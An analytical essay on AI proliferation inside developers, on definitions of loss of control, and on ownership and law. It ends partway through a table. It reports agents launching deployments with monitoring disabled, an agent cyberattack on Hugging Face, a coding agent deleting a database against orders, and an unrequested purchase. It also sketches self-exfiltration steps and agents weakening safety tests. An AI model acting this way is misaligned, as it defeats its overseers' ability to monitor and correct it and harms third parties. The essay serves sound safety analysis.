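# Whether AI Proliferation Requires Escape from Human Control

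## How AI copies multiply inside the company that made them

AI proliferation is growth in the number of running copies of AI models, along with the newer models those copies help build. The word comes from arms control, where it means the spread of weapons to new owners, and writers on AI policy often use it the same way. But a model can also multiply inside the company that made it. In 2026 the leading developers run thousands or tens of thousands of copies of their own models to get work done.

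Most older writing about losing control of AI imagined an AI escaping from its makers. When the makers order the copies themselves, it is less clear what control means. Practical control means being able to see what all the copies are doing, stop them in time and change what they work toward. The makers may lack these abilities even if they legally own the copies and gave permission for each one to run.

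### Weights, copies and agents

A trained AI model is a file containing billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives good answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can start a running instance of the model, or copy, by loading the weights into the memory of specialised chips. The chips then take in text and compute a continuation piece by piece.

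Training a leading model takes a great deal of time and money, but the developer only has to do it once. Running another copy takes little more than chip time and electricity. Often it doesn't even require a second set of weights in memory, because one loaded set can serve many separate jobs at the same time. A company that hires a person has to find someone, wait out a notice period and teach them the job. A new copy has all of the model's skills as soon as it starts, and the company can shut it down an hour later.

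An agent is a copy set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as code, files and other agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that work on their own for minutes or hours, using tools and trying again until they reach a solution. Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, so a person who launches one may end up with several.

OpenAI has shown how quickly a workforce of this kind can appear. It resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, by running about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, puts the output at 130 billion tokens (word fragments) and estimates that one person reading full time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it.

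Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. This definition fits a use of the model better than it fits the weights, since the same weights can serve both staff and paying customers. Stix and colleagues expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, because AI researchers' labor is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company. A company that can automate some of that labor gains a lead over its competitors, which helps it automate more.

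Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since told investors much the same. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company wrote in its stock market filing that each version of Claude helps build the next, and that the computing power it uses internally compounds the gains.

### Growth by escape and growth by order

In the older picture, the AI multiplies itself. It has a goal that its developers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and hard to reach after someone has switched the system off. So the AI has a reason to acquire resources, resist shutdown, and copy itself somewhere its developers cannot reach. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* gives a short version of this scenario as one of its examples, in which an AI exfiltrates itself (smuggles out its own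 weights) and then runs on servers that nobody monitors.

To escape the company's control, an AI has to complete several difficult steps in a row. It has to reach its weights, which are a very large file, and get them past the company's security. Then it has to find chips that can run them, and either pay for the chips or use them illicitly. After that it has to stay hidden, or at least stay running. Researchers have built tests for these skills, and a model that failed at any step would probably fail to escape.

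When the developer orders the copies, all of these obstacles disappear. The weights are already on the chips, the finance department pays for the electricity, and an engineer can restart any agent that crashes. The AI doesn't need to want more copies of itself, since the people around it want them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* opens with a short history of the company, in which staff wrote code and documents on their own laptops until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had coding agents that wrote and edited whole files. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, told a conference in June 2026 that he had been managing perhaps a few hundred agents that morning. Goldman (2026) quotes him as adding that on some days it is thousands or tens of thousands.

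The developer spends heavily on its internal copies. Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, first exceeded its monthly staff costs (excluding stock awards) in April 2026, and that this value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Those prices probably overstate Anthropic's own computing costs, but they give an idea of what the company gives up by not selling the capacity. A company can run as many copies as its budget and chip supply allow, while an escaped copy would have to run, at least at first, on whatever it could earn or steal.

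### How many agents, and how many hours

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that the public should be able to follow how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. The company also gave a snapshot of its own operations. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That count excludes any agents on its other internal systems and all the copies that serve customers.

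Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a separate report from the company's Anthropic Institute, which found that the combined working hours of all agents at Anthropic passed those of its human staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that individual employees direct were working six times as many hours as those employees. This ratio excludes agents that run autonomously, so the ratio for all agents should be higher. In the company's research organizations, it was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

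OpenAI measures its research agents' running time in agent workdays of eight hours each. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), before June 2026 the agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. In November the company raised the figure to 5.7. Pistillo and colleagues interpret this figure as agent workdays per human workday as well. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) reports it per researcher per calendar day, weekends included, and puts it at 11 times the level in May. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days in seven, the ratio per human workday is closer to 8, and growth since August is steeper than the rise from 3.1 to 5.7 suggests.

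None of these hours equals an hour of a person's work. Business Today also reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a human to answer. If the six-to-one ratio counts the waiting, those agents work only about 1.2 hours for each human hour. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer there who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

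Agents also fail often. In the November installment of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But a busy agent can write far faster than any person can read, as the Navier-Stokes run showed. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how much research gets done, but a better guide to how much activity someone would have to monitor.

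### Three claims to keep apart

The figures settle one claim outright: copies can multiply without escape. It happened throughout 2026, with the developers' approval and at their expense.

Whether people can lose control of copies that never escaped is disputed. Pistillo and colleagues argue that they can, because no developer can guarantee that its agents are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals the developer intended. Yet companies are giving the agents more and more of the work, then the checking of the work, and eventually the decisions. Apollo calls this process Handoff, and it is complete once no human directs, does, reviews or authorizes the research. Misaligned agents in that position could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the tests meant to detect misalignment. None of this requires a copy to leave the company. Leaving might even weaken the agents' position,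 because inside the company they have an employee's access.

The companies describe their present situation differently. According to OpenAI's September account, people there still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Mint reports that Anthropic found no area, among those it measured, in which Claude works fully autonomously. Pistillo and colleagues would mostly agree, since they also rate decision-making as the part of Handoff that has advanced least. The disagreement seems to be about how much those decisions matter. If people make the few large choices but see very little of the work that informs them, that could be called either control or the start of losing it, so the dispute is partly about what "loss of control" should mean.

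The claim that sanctioned growth deserves the same concern as escape doesn't follow from the previous one. Somebody could accept that a developer might lose control of the agents in its own buildings and still find that less alarming than escape, because the developer knows where the machines are. Somebody else could reply that agents inside the company have better chips than any escaped copy would, and help build the next model. There is also a reason for concern even if every copy does exactly what the company wants. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use its internal AI to gather economic and political power without anyone outside noticing.

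### Permission and control

Redwood Research, a group that works on containing AI systems that may be untrustworthy, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures. These are the measures the developer applies to every use of the model to prevent catastrophe, such as monitoring what it does and securing the weights. Examples include an AI smuggling itself out, a thief running a stolen model in another data center, and an AI hacking its own data center and running there while hiding its activity from its creators.

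A rogue deployment can be external, on hardware the developer does not control, or internal, in the developer's own data center. The model might start an internal one, but so might an employee who skips the safety steps out of laziness, or a hacker who has broken in but cannot get the weights out. This has already happened in some form. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Redwood distinguishes rogue deployments from catastrophes in which every safety measure was in place the whole time but failed to catch or prevent the problem.

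Whether the developer allowed a copy to run and whether anyone can control it are separate matters, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Practically controlled | Not practically controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned (the developer knowingly allowed the copy to run) | A coding agent on the company's main platform that fixes a bug while a monitor checks each action, then waits for an employee's reply | OpenAI's agents during their attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 |
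| Not sanctioned | A copy that an employee starts outside the monitored system to save time, and that colleagues find and switch off the same day (hypothetical) | A copy that has smuggled out its weights and runs on servers nobody watches, or one that runs unnoticed in the developer's own data center (both hypothetical) |

Fortune (2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The table sorts copies by whether they had permission to run, so these agents count as sanctioned because OpenAI was running them for its own research, even though nobody had sanctioned the attack. The case belongs in its cell only for a time, because OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, then brought it back under tighter restrictions. An attack on somebody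 else's server is not in itself an escape, because an agent can reach that server over the network while the model keeps running on its developer's computers.

The bottom right cell includes both escape in the older sense and hidden copies that never left the company. A developer would like all its AI copies to belong in the top left cell. A single well-behaved coding agent probably belongs there, but it is much less certain that 30,000 of them do.

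### A developer with 1,000 staff

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 employees, a number invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and 30,000 agents, a figure taken from Anthropic. The company owns the weights and the data centers. Its managers approved the use of the agents, a monitor checks what they do, and no copy has ever run outside those data centers.

There are 30 agents for each employee, and the agents run around the clock. They work 720,000 hours a day and the staff work 8,000, which comes to 90 agent hours for every human hour. If all 1,000 employees did nothing but watch the agents, each agent hour would get 40 seconds of human attention. If the agents were idle 80% of the time, as Anthropic's are in their sessions with employees, the ratio would fall to 18 to 1, and each hour of activity would get 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

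## What counts as losing control of an AI

Whether only forty seconds of human attention for each hour of agent work amounts to lost control depends on what the phrase means, and researchers haven't agreed on a definition. Gruetzemacher (2026) acknowledges this in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to AI emergencies, and chooses a definition that covers only catastrophes because the framework is meant for them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers for discussing loss of control at length without first establishing what control is, which leaves it unclear what people are supposed to be losing.

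### Setting goals and achieving them

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "control" in the engineering sense, to mean regulating a running system so that it behaves as desired despite disturbances, often by monitoring it and intervening. A thermostat does this for a room. Chin and colleagues find this sense too narrow, because a school teacher or a political party can be in control without any machinery to adjust. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions and reliably achieve them.

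Each condition rules something out. Nobody can plausibly attain faster-than-light travel, and nobody can reliably win the lottery without cheating, so people who have those goals are not in control of them. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise either, even if people want it to happen.

Chin and colleagues call whoever sets a goal an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to achieve it a "system". An entity can be a person, a company or a loose group such as a research community. Something can be both an entity and part of a system. A delivery company is an entity that uses its trucks and drivers as a system, but each driver is also an entity who plans the day's route. Similarly, a developer uses an AI agent as part of a system for doing research, but an agent that breaks its task into steps and chooses among them is also setting its own goals.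 Chin and colleagues are willing to call such an agent an entity without deciding whether it is conscious.

On this account, control is not mainly a relation between a person and an AI. People could keep control of what they care about without commanding every AI involved, and they could lose it without any AI gaining control. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with evidence that is easy to generate with AI. If judges can't check it all, the courts can no longer do their job, even though no AI is running them.

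### Four requirements

An entity must meet four requirements to be in control. It must be able to set and reset goals. Its system must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough variety in its responses to cope with whatever situations arise. The goals of the system's parts must also fit the goals of the whole well enough.

Resetting matters because plans fail. A tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can still have most of the holiday by taking another road or booking a later flight, but will lose all of it by refusing to change plans. A company can get stuck in the same way if it has spent so much on an AI system built around one objective that it is unwilling to change that objective.

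The control loop can break at any of its three stages. Sensing failed on Air France Flight 447, whose crew lost control of the aircraft after ice crystals briefly obstructed its airspeed sensors. A paramedic who arrives to find several critical patients may have all the information and still be unable to choose whom to treat first. A doctor can make the right decision about an infection, but the patient may still die because the antibiotics come too late. Whoever makes the decisions also needs a decent model of what they are trying to influence to predict what an intervention will do.

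The requirement of variety comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety. If ten kinds of trouble can affect a system, each needs a different response, and the system has only three responses, then seven kinds will get through no matter how well the system senses and decides. Chin and colleagues use a heating system as their example. It has to be powerful enough for a blizzard as well as a mild day, and it has to take the temperature often enough, because a thermostat that checks once a year won't keep a room warm. A system can also have the right response for every problem but be unable to handle them all at once. A company that can easily answer one complaint may miss its legal deadline if 1,000 arrive together.

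They also distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety). Only effective variety counts for control. For example, a heater may be powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard, but if it has been set never to run at full power, it lacks the effective variety to do so.

I think Ashby's law is the part of the account most directly relevant to large AI workforces, because thousands of agents can produce more kinds of situations than their supervisors have responses to. A master switch that stops every agent at once is a single response, which works well when everything has gone wrong but badly when only one agent in 30,000 has malfunctioned.

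The last requirement, goal alignment, is defined broadly. Two goals are aligned if working toward one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if it puts the other at risk. A driver who steals the load is misaligned with the delivery company, and so is one who collects a bonus for "deliveries" by scanning each barcode at the right address and keeping the parcels. A driver who spends the evenings learning the guitar is neither aligned nor misaligned, because that goal doesn't affect the company's. The rules that enforce alignment also reduce what the parts of the system can do. If a developer lets its agents run only a few approved commands, they will be more predictable but able to handle fewer problems. Philosophers disagree over whether alignment alone would be enough for control, but Chin and colleagues treat it as one of four requirements.

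Practical control has many of the same requirements. Seeing what the copies do is sensing, and stopping them is one kind of intervention. Changing what they work toward requires both the power to reset goals and agents that adopt the new goals. Variety is the easiest requirement to forget, because a lack of it only becomes apparent when something unexpected happens or too many things happen at once.

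### Whose control, and over which goal

Chin and colleagues also argue that nobody has absolute control, because no goal is certain, no control loop is perfect, no system can answer every disturbance, and any entity that works through others has to give them some power. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without directing each sheep. Sometimes an entity has to give up control at a low level to have it at a higher one, as when a manager gets better work from experts by leaving them alone.

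To say whether someone is in control, we need to specify who and at what level. Chin and colleagues define a function f(g, s) that gives "yes" if the system s can reliably achieve the plausible goal g. An entity controls a goal if it has some system available for which the function gives "yes". It can therefore control one goal but not another, even if one is a step toward the other. When the Titanic sank, the captain lost the ship and his life, and the company failed in its goal to carry its passengers safely. But some passengers only lost their luggage and arrived late, and still achieved the higher goals of surviving and getting to America.

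The same holds for the developer with 30,000 agents. Its board may want a new model by spring, while its security team wants to know about every change to the code that protects the weights. The agents could deliver the model on time while making more changes to that code than anyone can follow, which would leave the board in control of its goal but not the security team. People outside the company may also lack control, even if the developer controls its agents perfectly, because it might be using them for something that nobody else can influence.

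### The definitions in use

Most official definitions focus on the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required "no clear path to regaining control", which left open whether a loss that people could reverse at enormous expense would count. The 2026 definition includes such losses.

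According to the 2026 edition, loss of control requires an AI with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and an environment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. The propensity could come from misalignment, but a person could also instruct an AI to undermine control. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI for decisions. This exclusion matters here because a company whose staff gradually stop checking its AI agents would be a passive case.

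Gruetzemacher adopts the same 2026 definition but interprets it more broadly. The framework separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately undermines people, from accidental loss of control, which includes overdependence on AI and groups of agents that interact too fast for humans to oversee. The distinction matters in practice because an adversary adapts to whatever people do against it, while an accident among interacting agents should end once someone disconnects them. The two documents therefore use identical definitions but differ on whether loss of control requires an AI to be working against anyone.

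*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, sorts events by how bad they are and how hard they are to contain. The mildest category, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain, and the report doesn't count it as loss of control. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The cause can be misalignment or a malfunction.

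To find the boundaries, the Apollo researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They classed eight of these as bounded and four, all about extinction, as strict. They separated deviation from bounded loss using a threshold from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion (about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation).

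Apollo's graph plots severity against persistence, but the researchers used the same estimate of economic damage for both. The graph therefore has no proper place for an event that does little visible harm but is very hard to stop. A large AI workforce that nobody can steer, but that has so far done nothing terrible, would be such a case. Stix and colleagues seem aware of this weakness. They call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost because the damage has yet to appear.

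*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives the only one of these definitions designed for AI used inside the company that built it. The paper borrows methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen even though no single part has failed. Under its definition, a developer has lost control when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to its code, infrastructure, tests or deployment processes in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit is an important part of this definition. If a monitor raises the alarm half an hour late, 30,000 agents will have done another 15,000 hours of work, and whether that matters depends on what they could break in the meantime.

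Lawmakers have defined loss of control in less detail. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a ...". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code more fully, including a list of possible sources such as misalignment, deception, self-replication and "autonomously creating or improving AI models". The leading developers are now trying to get their agents to do the last of these.

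Read literally, the Code covers many incidents that have already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's entire database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest option. In both cases, somebody failed to direct an AI reliably. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the European market.

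California's SB 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers have to identify, respond to and report. The law also addresses a model evading its developer's control. That wording fits an AI that disables its monitor better than it fits employees who have stopped reading the logs, because evading is something the model does. A model could evade control without leaving its developer's computers. Carlucci and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor the European Code defines loss of control completely enough to guide oversight consistently. The Code does say what it means by the term, so the table includes it and leaves out SB 53.

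| Definition | Must a copy leave? | Must the AI be misaligned? | Must the loss be permanent? | Must harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | No | No, misalignment is one of several causes | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No, but the AI must tend to undermine control, whether from misalignment or on instruction | No, but regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible | Not by the wording, though it is meant for severe cases |
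| Stix and colleagues, bounded loss | No | No, a malfunction is enough | No, but containing it must be difficult | Yes, at least about $1.4 billion |
| Stix and colleagues, strict loss | No | No, a malfunction is enough | Yes | Yes, on the scale of extinction |
| Carlucci and colleagues | No | No | No | No, but people must be unable to prevent serious harm in time |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No, misalignment is one possible source | No | No, though a systemic risk must be able to affect the whole market |

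None of the definitions requires a copy of the AI to leave its developer's computers, and under most of them an escape alone would not be enough. If a copy got out and its developer found it and switched it off within the hour, at little cost, the event would not meet the 2026 Safety Report's definition, and Apollo would call it a deviation. The definitions differ mainly on how hard the loss must be to reverse and whether anything bad has to happen.

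### One faulty test and five verdicts

The developer with 30,000 agents shows how much the definitions differ. But as long as nothing goes wrong, none of them implies that the developer has lost control merely because it has 30 agents per employee.

Now suppose the agents rewrite some of the software that tests new models for dangerous behavior, and make a mistake that lets every model score too well. No agent intended this or tried to hide it. The monitor flags nothing, because it looks for forbidden actions and the agents took none. Three weeks later an employee happens to notice that the scores look odd. The company pauses its agents within an hour, delays its next model, and spends a month repairing the damage.

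Under the 2026 Safety Report's definition, this is not loss of control, because the agents had no tendency to undermine anyone and the company could stop them at any time. Under Apollo's categories, it is a deviation if the delay and repairs cost less than $1.4 billion. The European Code is harder to apply. The developer never lost the ability to shut its models down, but for three weeks it was not reliably directing them. Because the Code uses "or" in listing these abilities, losing one of them may be enough.

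Carlucci and colleagues' definition probably applies. The staff reversed the changes before they caused harm, but only because somebody happened to look, and under this definition keeping control requires being able to reverse such changes reliably. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on which goal was at stake. The company lost control of the goal of measuring how dangerous its models are, through a failure of sensing. It kept control, narrowly, of the higher goal of not releasing a dangerous model.

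If the employee had noticed a month after the release, the company would have lost the higher goal too. Carlucci and colleagues' verdict would be much firmer, and Apollo's would depend on how much the damage cost. Apollo could put two companies in different categories even if they made the same mistake and missed it for the same length of time, because one company's customers happened to suffer greater losses. This seems right for a government deciding which emergencies to prepare for, but it is less useful to a manager who wants to know in advance whether the company is still in control.

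Deliberate deception by the agents would not by itself make this a loss of control. If they had made the tests easier on purpose and concealed it, they would satisfy the Safety Report's condition about propensity, but the company could still pause them within an hour, so regaining control would not be extremely costly. It could be if the company had come to depend on the agents so heavily that pausing them meant losing a year of research to its competitors. The definition doesn't specify whose losses count, and the loss might be small for the public but ruinous for the company's shareholders.

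### The objection from badly run companies

One objection to definitions that don't require an escape is that they cover too much. Companies often make mistakes that their managers are slow to learn about. If unread logs and unnoticed errors count as lost control, then every badly run company has lost control of something, and people can no longer use the term to identify the cases to worry about. Stix and colleagues similarly worry that loose use of the term will lead to false alarms and teach policymakers to ignore it.

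This objection applies most strongly to Chin and colleagues, because they accept the conclusion. Under their definition, a person who misses a train, a company that damages goods and a government that loses an election have all lost control. One of their cases is a Starbucks Korea promotion from May 2026, which advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly produced. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some of them signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The company sacked its chief executive. The case is a good example of authorization without oversight, but it is also a fairly ordinary office failure, since a careless copywriter could have caused the same scandal.

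They reply that control comes in degrees, and that what matters is whether an entity can recover. The payment company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant, which it said did the work of 700 people. The assistant answered routine questions quickly, but service got worse in unusual cases, and the company started hiring people again. Klarna had lost some of the range of ways it could respond to customers. But it noticed, changed its mind and had the means to reverse course, so it kept control at the level where it makes such decisions.

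This explains how a company can lose control of something without being in serious trouble, but it answers only part of the complaint, because everyone has still lost control to some degree. Carlucci and colleagues use a more helpful criterion, counting ordinary governance failings, poor software and security lapses only when these plausibly contribute to people being unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the AI is doing in time. A developer with chaotic hiring and a wasteful budget has not lost control of its agents if its staff can still find out what the agents changed last week and undo it before it does serious damage. If the staff can't do that, the developer has lost control, even if it is profitable and looks well managed.

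Their filter also suggests why losing control of AI might need a separate term from bad management. A careless employee works at the speed of one person, so a colleague can usually catch up by reading the work. The developer's agents produce far more work than its staff could read, and some of it goes into the tests and monitors that the staff would use to check the rest. Bad management may well be the cause in both cases, but with agents the developer has less time to fix the problem and less reason to trust its tests and monitors.

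Controlling an AI takes more than the ability to turn everything off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the practical ability to intervene as a property of the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines. It depends on whether people can observe what matters and trace it to its source, whether those responsible have effective authority, and whether they can interrupt one part while the essential work continues. A developer might have a working off switch and still meet none of these conditions. Its degree of control would depend on measurable things, such as how long a harmful change goes unnoticed, how much of the work built on that change staff can undo, and how much of the company has to stop while they undo it.

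## What legal ownership of the copies gives a developer

Legal ownership, or title, means having enforceable rights over the weights, the computers and the output. To decide who owns the developer's 30,000 agents, a court would look at contracts and at who trained the model. It wouldn't need to know how long the agents' mistakes go unnoticed or how much of their work the staff could undo.

### The rights and burdens of an owner

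An owner can keep other people from using the weights, usually by protecting them as a trade secret. It can sell, license or delete them without giving the copies the notice or reasons it might have to give an employee. If somebody takes the weights, the owner can ask the police to investigate and a court to order their return. Injured people are also likely to sue the owner first, although courts usually ask whether it was careless, not just whether it owned the weights.

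These rights are incomplete. Many developers rent their chips from a cloud company, so they have a contractual right to use the machines but don't own them. It is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, and American law does not grant copyright in output without a human author. But these gaps don't give the AI any ownership. A copy is not a legal person, so it can't hold property or pay damages, and it would not become the owner of its weights by secretly copying them elsewhere.

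Stealing a model doesn't make the thief its owner. If the thief runs it in another data center, the developer has the same claim to the weights as before but no practical control over the stolen copies. It may still have excellent control over its own copies. If the thief published the weights, the developer could lose its trade secret, because the law doesn't protect information that is generally known.

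Neglect doesn't end ownership either. Means (1931) observed in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* that an owner who does nothing is still an owner, whereas we would hardly call someone who never acted a manager. A child can own a business that a guardian runs. Two developers could hold identical legal titles to 30,000 agents each, even if only one of them knows what its agents did last week. We therefore can't tell from legal title which workforce is under control.

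### Owners who do not control

Means was writing about companies whose shareholders had little say in them. He and the lawyer Adolf Berle developed the argument in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which became a founding text on corporate governance. In the 1931 study, Means distinguished owners, who have the main interests in a business, from those in control, who have the main powers over it, and from managers, who do the work of running it. He determined who controlled a company by looking at who could actually choose most of its board.

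He applied this test to the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. Managers controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. Owners of at least half the shares controlled only 11% of the companies, which held 6% of the wealth. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of one percent of its shares. In companies like this, a small shareholder could either not vote or sign the vote over to a committee the managers had picked, so the managers could in effect choose their own successors.

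Means acknowledged that many of these classifications were careful guesses, and later historians have questioned how typical the pattern was. Cheffins and Bank (2009) reviewed the historical work in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and found mixed evidence, but they still consider the separation of ownership and control a suitable starting point for studying American companies.

One of Means's cases shows how an owner can misjudge how much control it has. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had dominated Standard Oil of Indiana for years with 14.5% of the votes. When he asked its chairman to resign, the chairman refused and didn't let him use the company's machinery for collecting shareholders' votes. Rockefeller won the election in 1929, but only after an expensive campaign that both sides thought they were winning. The earlier years without conflict had given him little evidence of who would win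 one. A developer whose agents have always done what it asked may not know much more about how much control it has over them.

In an AI company, the chain of authority runs from shareholders to the board, then to managers, staff and agents. The weights belong to the company rather than its shareholders. As Means pointed out, Henry Ford likewise owned no factories in law, only shares in the company that owned them.

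Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 shows how loosely control of a company can be tied to ownership of it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven co-founders will have about 3.2% of the ordinary shares after the sale, or roughly 22% between them. They will also vote one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, bringing their total to about 61%. But an independent trust, not the founders, has the power to choose most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust holds this power through another special share, which gives it no economic rights. By Means's test, the trust therefore controls Anthropic without any financial stake in it. However, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and can only replace directors, who would then have to do it.

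Within a company, the law gives people reasons to do their jobs. Directors have legal duties to the company, managers can lose their positions, and staff have contracts, savings and reputations, and can go to prison. An AI agent has none of these things to lose. The company has more legal power over an agent than over any employee, because it owns the agent outright, but it can't sue the agent or threaten it with jail. The agent's obedience therefore has to come from its training and from technical limits on what it can do.

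The comparison with shareholders also has limits. The railroad's owners lost control because there were so many of them that each had too little at stake to pay attention. A developer is a single owner with good reason to pay attention, but it has too much to monitor. Managers in 1929 also had interests of their own, while AI agents may have none that conflict with the company's. Means's study is good evidence that owners can lose control of a business while it runs normally, but it doesn't show whether this has happened at an AI company.

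### How the law reaches copies that nobody releases

Lawmakers wrote most AI rules with released products in mind, but some of the rules apply more broadly. Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". A company that gives AI agents to its staff in Europe could therefore have duties under the Act even if no customer uses those agents. The Act exempts systems that a company builds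 and uses solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover AI that speeds up commercial model development.

The rules for general-purpose models are harder to apply, because they depend on a company placing a model on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, a model counts as placed on the market once it is part of a system that somebody puts into service. But the recital makes an exception for a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Official guidelines make the same distinction, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird.

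Agents that write the code for a company's chatbot look essential to a product, but agents that explore ideas for a model two generations away may not be. Copies of one model could be doing both at the same time. Apollo Research considers it an open question whether the Act applies to internal systems at all, though it offers four interpretations that could cover them.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is more explicit about internal use. It requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services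 a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed the internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use. Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines "extensively", so it is unclear when experiments with a model become use that requires a review. They also criticize the rules for being written as if a system stays much the same between assessments. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company doesn't have to disclose anything new if it has judged each change too small to matter. The developer with 30,000 agents would run them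 for about 65 million agent hours between quarterly summaries.

Officials also have little to check the summaries against. Customers complain about released products and outside researchers test them, but neither happens with an internal system. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators have inspectors at the plants with access to live monitoring data. California's officials get a summary without the evaluation data behind it. A proposed federal law would let officials request code and weights, but Kwon and Casper object that officials would first have to know which companies to ask. This seems less of a problem with the leading developers, which announce how heavily they use their own models, than with a company that says nothing. But officials may still not know which of the leading developers' unreleased models to ask about.

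### Which duties depend on oversight

Hardly any of these duties come from owning the copies. California's duties under SB 53 apply to whoever trained the model, if the training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that sold its weights would still be their developer, and a buyer that only ran them would not become one. Usually the same company trains, owns and runs a model, so this rarely makes a difference. It matters more whether the company could meet its duties without knowing what its agents are doing.

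| Duty | Who owes it | Could a company meet it without seeing what its agents do? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (SB 53) | The large developer that trained the model | Yes |
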